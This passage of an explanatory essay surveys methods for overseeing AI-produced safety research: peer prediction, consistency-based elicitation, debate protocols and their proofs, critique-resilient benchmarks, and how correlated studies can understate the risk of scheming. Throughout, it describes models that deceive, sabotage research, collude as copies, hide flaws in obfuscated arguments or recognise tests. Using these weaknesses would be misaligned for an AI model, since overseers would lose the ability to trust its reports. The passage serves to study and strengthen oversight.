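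In their main experiment, the researchers used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model as participants and told one to deceive. They also trained a model of this type to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, a judge that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

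This is encouraging for weak overseers, but the method depends on what the other participants do. With three honest copies and one deceptive one, an honest answer best predicts the others' answers. If most of the copies told the same lie, the lie would predict their answers better. The theorems cover a single participant who lies, and Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs more research. Copies of a scheming model might collude especially easily, since each could work out what the others would say without communicating.

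Peer prediction also has the same ambiguity as the three-judge formula. If every participant swapped yes and no, and the experts learned to expect this, the answers would predict one another just as well. Even perfectly honest participants report only what they believe, so the method would have rewarded nineteenth-century physicists for saying that the aether existed.

### Looking for consistent answers

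An inconsistency proves there is an error somewhere. Suppose an AI judge compares safety reports in pairs to decide which is more likely to be correct, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. At least one of these verdicts is wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about the reports. If this happens in 15 of 100 separate groups of three, the judge has made at least 15 mistakes in 300 comparisons, an error rate of at least 5%.

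But consistent verdicts put no upper limit on the error rate. A judge that always prefers the longer report will never contradict itself, no matter how often it is wrong.

Unsupervised elicitation makes the more optimistic assumption that a model already represents what is true and that true answers fit together unusually well. Contrast-consistent search looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that confidently classifies one of a statement and its negation as true and the other as false. Internal coherence maximisation searches for true-or-false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Neither method uses answers known to be correct. In earlier research, training on labels from internal coherence maximisation worked as well as training on correct labels when the training set was small.

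Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too favourable to these methods. They tested several of the methods, including contrast-consistent search and a variant of the second method that needs less compute, on data with difficulties they expect in real use. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a model on simple questions with known answers in the hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones.

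Methods that look for consistency can find patterns other than truth that are just as consistent. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution made much less difference. In another test, the methods had to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

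A second difficulty is that an overseer looking for sabotage will have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. The researchers asked the methods to rank sequences of computer commands by how suspicious they were. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

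Some questions also have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, hoping the methods would give high confidence for the mathematics and low confidence for the political values. All the methods gave almost as much confidence for the political values as for the mathematics. This is a bad sign for conceptual questions, where an overseer most needs to know when a model is only guessing.

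Combining several methods helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues used older models and did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. They also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the search, so their results could be too optimistic.

Even these experiments needed an answer key for one step. Contrast-consistent search divides statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. The researchers labeled the groups whichever way matched more of the known answers. An overseer without an answer key would need another way to label them, perhaps using a few statements that she can check.

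She would also have no warning if the method had found the wrong pattern. Canavan and colleagues say such a failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic. When a model judges safety reports, one obvious wrong pattern is whether a human reviewer would approve the report, rather than whether the report is sound. Labels based on approval could be perfectly consistent, and they would match the truth wherever people can check it.

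### Specialists who can only rule things out

Partitioned supervision avoids much of this difficulty by using people who know part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a specialist can often reject an answer in her own field without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease but not know what is wrong with him.

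Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and each answer falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the experimenters choose one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in her field. If she says yes, they have the correct answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer was equally likely to be ruled out.

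They then look at the questions where the specialist said no, and count how often the AI system avoided the rejected answer. Call this share *q*. If the AI system is right, it always avoids the rejected answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen the rejected answer with probability 1/(*K* − 1). So 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), where *A* is the system's accuracy, and rearranging gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)·*q* − (*K* − 2)

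With four options and a *q* of 90%, we can calculate the accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% without knowing the correct answer to any of these questions.

Each rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so matching the precision of *n* correct answers takes (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*)·*n* rejections. In this example, 386 rejections would replace 100 correct answers. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of label, which is useful because the specialists will sometimes say yes.

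This calculation needs the specialists to be reliable. It does not need several judges to make independent mistakes, as the three-judge formula does, because the specialists supply knowledge about the answers. Suppose each specialist fails to recognise a fifth of the cases in her own field, and the AI system is as accurate on those cases as on the others. About 6% of the rejected answers would then be correct, *q* would fall to about 86%, and the system's estimated accuracy would be 59% instead of 70%. The formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1, so specialists' mistakes affect the estimate more when there are more options.

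The method suits medical diagnosis better than a safety report. A statistician could rule out that a test used too few samples, and an interpretability researcher could rule out a mistake in how the agent measured the model's internal activity. But nobody has a complete list of the ways the report's conclusion could be wrong, with a specialist for each. If the flaw is outside all of their fields, each specialist can correctly say it isn't in hers, and the report will still be unsound.

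## Proofs about protocols and answers that survive criticism

An overseer's verdicts may deserve trust because of how she reaches them, even if nobody can score the verdicts themselves. Suppose an AI agent's argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. A judge with time to check five random steps has only a 5% chance of checking the false one. If a second AI system points out the false step, the judge needs to assess only this one, and her verdict on the whole argument is as reliable as her judgement of that step.

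This is why debate might work on arguments far too long for the judge to read. But the debaters choose which step the judge checks. A judge who is right about 95 steps in 100 is still wrong about five, and a dishonest debater can hide an error in one of those five or attack one of them when the argument is sound. The judge could therefore be much less accurate in a debate than on randomly chosen steps.

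### Debate as an interactive proof

Computer scientists study such exchanges as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. A good protocol is complete, meaning an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

A single prover is enough for a very large class of mathematical problems, because the verifier can use the exact rules of the computation. Human judgement has no rules that anyone can write down, so theorists treat it as a black box, where only the questions and answers are visible. The classic single-prover theorems fail when a computation includes one.

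A second prover that competes with the first gets around this difficulty. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They proved that optimal play before such a judge solves any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

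The debaters can achieve this by repeatedly halving the dispute. One states what the computation looked like at its midpoint, the other says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds reduce a million-step computation to a single step, which the judge can check. However, optimal play may require an astronomical amount of computing, and the theorem doesn't cover debaters who cannot find the best move.

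*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this weakness for a narrower set of problems. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, a debater writes out the whole argument, its opponent names a step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

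Another version allows for disagreement among human raters. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. It must also state the probability that a human rater would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. This version needs more human judgements when small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the conclusion, and when the conclusion is very sensitive to such errors, it may not save any human effort.

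Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people could have checked the whole written argument, given enough time, and that the honest debater can predict their judgements accurately. They also define human judgements as correct, so their proof shows that a debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by checking everything. This would be very useful where checking everything would take too long, but it doesn't help if careful people would still be wrong.

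### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

Suppose the debaters are discussing a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. After a few rounds, the judge will probably end up checking a range that contains no factors, and the dishonest debater will win.

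Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debater write out the complete argument, but it loses the efficiency of examining only the disputed parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that efficiency by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. This repeats until the last subclaim, which is settled by human judgement. The prover's reward depends on how far off the probabilities were and on whether it got the direction of the error right.

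Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns the prover very little.

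The theorem shows that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that can limit the prover's average reward. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, so the protocol may reject good work but should not approve bad work because of instability. Splitting a claim into fewer subclaims requires much less computing power, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten.

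Under the theorem's conditions, developers could also use the prover's average reward to tell, without an answer key, whether training had made its answers nearly always right. But they would need to know that the estimator performed well, because a prover could earn a high reward for wrong answers against a weak one.

Proofs can contain mistakes too. An earlier version of this paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. For doubly-efficient debate, the researchers had formalised the theorem about disagreeing raters in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This greatly reduces the risk of such an error, although Lean can't check whether the theorem's assumptions describe real debates.

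### Arguments that are too sensitive to error

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The debaters agree in advance how the truth of a claim follows from its subclaims, for example by majority vote. One debater lists the subclaims and says which are true. The other calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes among them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.

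Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption, and the first debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the first debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A second debater who doesn't know which 17 can still find one about a quarter of the time by picking at random. With three levels of this kind, a single debate would expose a false claim at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates would do so 95% of the time. Checking every question at the lowest level could take 99³, or almost a million, human judgements.

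If the first debater had said that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake could change the conclusion, and the second debater might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject such arguments, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on so many uncertain judgements all being right.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for every question rather than on average over many, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can solve these problems with substantially fewer checks.

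The 100-step argument is the worst case for this approach, because a single false step anywhere invalidates it. Ordinary debate works well if the opponent can find the false step. If it can't, it has a 1% chance of picking the right step at random, and a protocol with a strict sensitivity limit would reject the argument even if every step were true. An AI agent writing a safety report might be able to rely on overlapping evidence, so that no single mistake matters too much. But if the report depends on one judgement about how far results carry over from a small model to a large one, the agent may have no way to make the report less sensitive to that judgement.

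All these protocols need two debaters of similar ability, with a reason to oppose each other. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover can be enough if a few wrong human judgements would not change the result. In one of the paper's protocols, the prover first commits cryptographically to a full list of questions and human answers, so it cannot change them later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from those answers, and the verifier asks people a random sample of the questions.

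If the conclusion still holds when 5% of the answers are wrong, the verifier needs to ask 40 questions, whether the list contains a thousand answers or a million. A prover with more than 5% wrong answers would escape detection at most 13% of the time, and repeating the whole procedure reduces this probability. But if one wrong answer in 100 would overturn the conclusion, the formula gives more than 200 checks, so sampling saves nothing. An earlier theorem shows that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocol.

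### When people make mistakes in checking

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* starts from the fact that people can make mistakes even in simple checks. A person examines one model's claim by choosing what to check and asking the model for details. Each passed check counts as evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a preset threshold. She rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

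More checks catch more false claims, but they also make a true claim more likely to be wrongly rejected. Suppose someone reviews a conference schedule with 1,000 requirements, and any bad schedule breaks at least 5% of them. If she never makes a mistake, 59 random checks reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to just under 5%. But if she wrongly marks 1% of satisfied requirements as broken, a perfect schedule will pass all 59 checks only 55% of the time.

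One of the paper's theorems limits the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. Another gives a minimum chance of accepting a true claim, but that minimum depends on how reliably the model gives adequate answers to the person's questions. Applying either theorem requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly. For a schedule, random selection provides the first number and an experiment could measure the second. For the claim that a new model is not scheming, nobody knows how to obtain either.

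The theory also excludes statements without a definite truth value, which rules out some conceptual questions. The researchers tested a version of the procedure in which a second AI model played the human. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### What the proofs leave to experiment

Together, the theorems about debate leave several premises for experiments to test:

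- Judges are right about the smallest questions, including the ones that a dishonest debater picks to mislead them.
- An honest debater can find flaws or estimate probabilities well enough, and can predict what people will say.
- Training produces debaters that play close to the best strategies.
- The debaters really compete, which copies of a scheming model might not do.
- The task splits into parts in a way that meets the theorem's conditions.

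The judges' accuracy is the most important of these, because every protocol ends with a human judgement and no proof can correct a systematic mistake in it. The strongest AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments sometimes got logic problems wrong even after the honest debater had correctly explained the flaw.

Leike proposed a test of whether AI assistance helps evaluators find flaws. Experimenters take a model's answer to a real question and make a copy with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator only one version, at random, with or without AI assistance, and ask whether it contains the flaw. They don't need to know whether the original answer was right, only that the copy is worse. In an earlier study by his team, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read AI critiques.

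This design could work for safety reports, since it is easier to damage an argument on purpose than to certify that it is sound. But it measures how well people find planted flaws, which may differ from the flaws that training produces. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might detect that someone had altered the text instead of understanding what was wrong with it.

### Parts that are still fuzzy

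Existing protocols assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. The UK AI Security Institute objects that even the smallest questions may be fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI system is scheming. This is much narrower than asking whether the system is safe to deploy, but experts could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

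Bowkis and colleagues accept the reply that decomposition can still help as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But that may not be enough if the overseer has to judge every part. Suppose she would correctly approve 60% of sound reports after reading them whole. If she judges ten parts separately and approves a report only when all ten seem right, she needs to be about 95% accurate on each part to do as well, assuming her errors are independent.

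Debate does better here because the judge assesses only one part. With 90% accuracy on each part, she would be right about 90% of reports, provided that the honest debater finds the right part and the dishonest one can't steer her towards a question she finds unusually hard.

Some early experiments suggest that parts of an argument can be difficult to judge in isolation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 study in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their views on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. A narrower question can be harder to answer if the judge loses necessary context. Even when people judge the parts well, somebody still has to combine their judgments, which is difficult when the evidence has shared sources of error.

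### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike gives a more general reason for optimism, arguing that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose a good phone without knowing how to build one. Most computer scientists also believe that many problems are much harder to solve than to check.

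Leike proposes using this in stages. People first train an AI assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone. With its help, they evaluate harder tasks and train a better assistant on those, and so on. At the second stage, they could get alignment research that is free of any flaw they would recognise if someone pointed it out. Leike's main worry is that nobody knows how to tell which stage a task belongs to. A model might identify the stage more accurately than its trainers do, and behave well only on tasks they can check.

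Bowkis and colleagues think Leike's principle applies poorly to alignment research. Scientists have often rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones, and fields with less decisive tests than physics, such as psychology, have been worse at correcting these mistakes. AI agents may also make errors that human reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will be under pressure to read a lot of this work quickly, and some future solutions may rely on concepts that people cannot understand.

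Leike's argument works best for flaws that someone has already pointed out. But approving a program means concluding that it has no serious bugs, which may be harder than writing it. Leike mentions cryptography as an exception to his principle, because encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. The obfuscated argument about primes relies on the same kind of exception, since multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product may be practically impossible.

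Alignment research probably contains problems of both kinds. If an agent has made a coding mistake or used the wrong statistical test, a critic can usually show a person exactly what is wrong. If the agent has overestimated how much a small model reveals about a large one, the critic may only be able to offer a competing judgement. Leike's principle is therefore a better reason to use AI critics than to believe a report in which they find nothing wrong.

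### Answers that nobody has refuted

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, test what happens if we accept an answer simply because no critic has refuted it. They call such an answer critique-resilient. The method is meant for questions whose answers people can't check as a whole, but where a critic can show an error by pointing to something small, such as a counterexample or an invalid step.

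The experiment used eight AI models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question per area, with up to five attempts to produce a valid question. The researchers used a question only if the model's own answer survived criticism from all the other models and nobody showed that the question was badly posed. The other models then tried to answer it. The model that wrote the question could accept each answer, or claim that it contained a specific error or was too obscure to check. After a short debate, the models not involved in the dispute voted on the claim. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where the vote was not unanimous.

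The models answered valid questions 1,819 times. The authors accepted 1,201 of these answers and challenged the rest. The judging models unanimously upheld 566 of the challenges, rejected 10 and left 44 for people to decide. The researchers then scored the models with a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings:

chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *θ*))

Here *β* is the strength of the model that answers and *θ* is the difficulty of the question. Both come from wins and losses, so the method needs no answer key or difficulty ratings. The scores predicted the results of unseen contests with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. They also had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, though the eight models differed enormously in ability,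 which made them easier to rank.

Marro and colleagues also report that weak models can judge disputes reliably. The ranking barely changed when an AI model, even GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators. But the judges had upheld almost every challenge, so a model that always sided with the critic would also have done well.

A related test has the same limitation. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. It judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, but agreed with GPT-3.5 on 95% of critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the F1 scores they report for critiques are almost exactly what we would get if the two models had never agreed that a critique was wrong. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether weak models can recognise a bad critique, which they would need to do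 to protect a sound answer from a dishonest critic.

Some wrong answers survived. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found that 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and models make more of the same mistakes as they become more accurate. According to GPT-5.4, the strongest models also answered about 97% of these questions correctly. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what would survive on questions that most strong models get wrong.

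How much survival should reassure us depends on how good the critics are. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, that critics never refute a correct one, and that they refute a share *c* of the wrong ones. The probability that a surviving answer is correct is then

1 / (1 + (1 − *c*)) = 1 / (2 − *c*)

This is 91% if *c* is 90%, but only 67% if *c* is 50%. Estimating *c* requires answers known to be wrong, so this method still needs the labels we lack. In this experiment, an ordinary answer also had to get past only one critic, the author of the question.

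Marro and colleagues say that surviving criticism does not prove an answer correct, and that the method suits fields where small, checkable evidence can expose an error. Safety reports only partly fit. A critic could show that an agent misread a transcript or left out a failed test, but would find it harder to show that the agent gave an experiment too much weight. A rule that accepts any unrefuted answer would let that last mistake through.

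The method's advantage is that people can repeat it. A company could keep every safety report its reviewers approved and let each new generation of critics attack them. Whenever a critic found a serious flaw that people could confirm, the company would learn that a reviewer had approved an unsound report, which is the kind of case needed to estimate *f*. Counting these cases would give only a lower limit on the number of bad approvals, and the company would find them after it had acted on the reports.

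## Combining the evidence into a judgement of safety

The reviewer in the opening case has to combine everything she has read into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues call any such estimate an overall safety assessment, whether it is a safety case, a risk report, a collection of experimental results or one person's opinion.

In one proposed research programme, each agent (Agent N) helps to assess its successor (Agent N+1). The assessment of Agent N+1 must therefore also cover whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

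Doubts about one agent carry over to the next. Suppose the researchers put the risk that Agent N+1 is scheming at 2% if Agent N worked honestly, but at 50% if Agent N was scheming and sabotaged the research. If there is a 7% chance that Agent N was scheming, the risk for Agent N+1 is

0.93 × 2% + 0.07 × 50% ≈ 5.4%

About two-thirds of this comes from the doubt about Agent N, which more research by Agent N can't remove. Bowkis and colleagues mostly set sabotage aside because they think the chain can fail without it. Even honest agents and careful reviewers could combine sound studies into a badly wrong estimate.

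### Ten favourable studies

The example is ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The reviewer does not know that the papers share an assumption, such as the "persona selection model", a theory that a chatbot acts out a character selected during training from the many it learned to imitate. The paper describing this example gives no numbers, but some simple ones show how much the shared assumption could matter.

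Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% probability of scheming, which is odds of 0.25. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the model is not scheming and 0.4 if it is, so each favourable result halves the odds. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results reduce the odds to

0.25 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

which is a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that the shared assumption has a 30% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model also passes each study with probability 0.8. The studies then can't distinguish a scheming model from a safe one, and the odds are

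0.25 × (0.7 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ + 0.3) ≈ 0.075

or a probability of about 7%, nearly 300 times higher.

| Favourable studies | Probability of scheming if independent | Probability of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 7% |

The first few studies help a lot, but the next ninety add almost nothing. The reviewer also can't tell from the results that anything is wrong. Ten favourable results raise the probability that the assumption is false from 30% to about 35%, because a scheming model is more likely to pass if the studies don't work.

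Adding studies that rest on different assumptions helps more than adding studies that rest on the same one. If five of the ten studies depended on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 30% chance of being false, the probability of scheming would fall to 2.5%. Testing the original assumption would help even more. If an experiment cut its chance of being false from 30% to 5%, the probability of scheming would be about 1.3%, even with all ten studies still depending on it.

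But the reviewer has to know about the assumption, and somebody has to supply the 30%. A colleague who chose 10% instead would put the probability of scheming at 2.5%, and one who chose 50% would put it at 11%. Once there are ten studies, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting probability and this figure, neither of which comes from the studies.

Correlations in real evidence would be harder to identify. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to agents with the same weights and training, to biases that human reviewers share, and to common methods and concepts. It is easy to notice when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but comparing papers in pairs can miss a connection among three. If we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, any two of these three results are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change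 suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

A company could have an agent pick a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Debate doesn't solve the problem either. It usually breaks a claim into steps that logically imply the conclusion, but here each part yields a probability, and the probabilities are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. This would measure how well agents combine evidence, though the causes that link ordinary events may be much easier to see than those that link alignment papers.

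### Whether errors by AI researchers are harder to spot

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, so the case for special caution about AI-made research depends on the problem being worse there. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to find. They support these reasons with argument and examples rather than a comparison of error rates.

Optimisation pressure, which leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss, is probably the most important. However, this alone doesn't mean that more errors get through. Suppose a body of human research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, missing 90 in total. If training removes 90 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers will catch only 26% of the remaining errors instead of 55%, but they will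 miss 81 rather than 90.

Approved work gets worse if training also turns obvious errors into subtle ones. If 45 of the 90 obvious errors became subtle, reviewers would miss 117 errors. In Greenblatt's experience, runs with cheating got less done but looked better. This suggests that something like this happens, but doesn't show how often it happens in research.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, like the file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues add that a model might recognise a test from subtle clues about who wrote it, which a reviewer would not think to check. Reviewers can learn from such cases, and a simple program could search for revealing file names. So this reason is strongest for new kinds of agent, and would remain serious only if each generation of agents made new mistakes faster than reviewers learned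 about the old ones.

The evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes is much better. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones would. The experiment tested short questions, not research, but the same causes should apply to agents that share weights. An advantage of shared mistakes is that once somebody finds an error in one agent's paper, people know what to look for in all the other papers.

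The volume of research creates pressure to review it quickly. A company can relieve some of this pressure by checking a random sample, but sampling is much less useful for finding connections between papers, since ten papers form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million.

Finally, a solution to aligning superintelligent systems may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Unlike with the other problems, the reviewer would know that she hadn't understood. She could refuse to approve the work, at the risk of rejecting a correct solution. An error would go undetected only if she approved the work anyway, perhaps because competitors were moving ahead or because earlier agents had usually been right.

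### Using empirical research to improve the tools

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because agents could run a huge number of experiments to improve the evaluation tools themselves, including scalable oversight and ways to detect scheming. In the ten-study example, this would mean using agents to test the shared assumption rather than to write an eleventh study that relies on it.

He also expects help from outside the field. Companies that want to automate other sciences, or research on AI capabilities, will face many of the same evaluation problems and have commercial reasons to solve them. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less, so companies may accept weaker solutions, and that the automation of other sciences may come too late to help with alignment.

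Carlsmith's plan seems right about what agents should work on first. Whether it is enough depends on the assumptions that remain after the experiments. Researchers can test a lie detector on models trained to lie, but not on a future model that learned to deceive by itself. Someone still has to estimate the chance that the detector would fail on such a model, though the estimate may be lower than it was before the experiments.

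### Writing the premises down

A safety case can at least show where such judgements enter. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one in 2025, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims.

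| Claim | Evidence that people could collect | What has no direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Its results against strong opponents | Whether it has avoided better strategies that training never found |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Theorems about debate, and trials with known answers | Whether this holds on questions without known answers |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Debate scores on its current work | Whether honesty has fallen while the scores stayed high |
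| The company's use of the agent can tolerate some errors | Exercises in which people plant false results | Whether it could tolerate the errors a scheming agent would choose |

Writing the claims separately lets a reviewer put bounds on the effect of correlation. Suppose she is 90% confident in each of the four claims. The probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if their failures are independent, 90% if the failures always occur together, and 60% if they never overlap. The probability is therefore at least 60%, however the claims are related. Correlation helps here because the argument needs every claim, but it does harm in the ten-study example because the studies are supposed to back one another up.

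The 90% is still a judgement. The claim that some errors are tolerable is especially doubtful in the opening case, where a company asks an agent whether the next model is scheming and may act on that single answer. A false result in one experiment out of hundreds, by contrast, may do little damage.

Bowkis and colleagues mention a method from safety-case research that could help, the Bayesian belief network. It is a diagram that records which claims depend on which others and with what probabilities. A reviewer could use it to see that all ten studies depend on one assumption, but only if the person who drew the diagram had noticed that dependence.

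### Outside review in practice

AI companies already publish assessments of this kind, such as Anthropic's 186-page second risk report from August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research and development at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

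METR examined the section on automated research as part of a larger investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also read a private version of the risk report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

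In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also disagreed with how Anthropic described the speed of its progress. The public report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,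 research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. Readers could not have found this problem from the public report alone.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. An index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

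This is the ten-study problem on a smaller scale, because more scores of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without showing which assumption is right. The index also consists of easily verified tasks, and Infobae reports that METR warned it could therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

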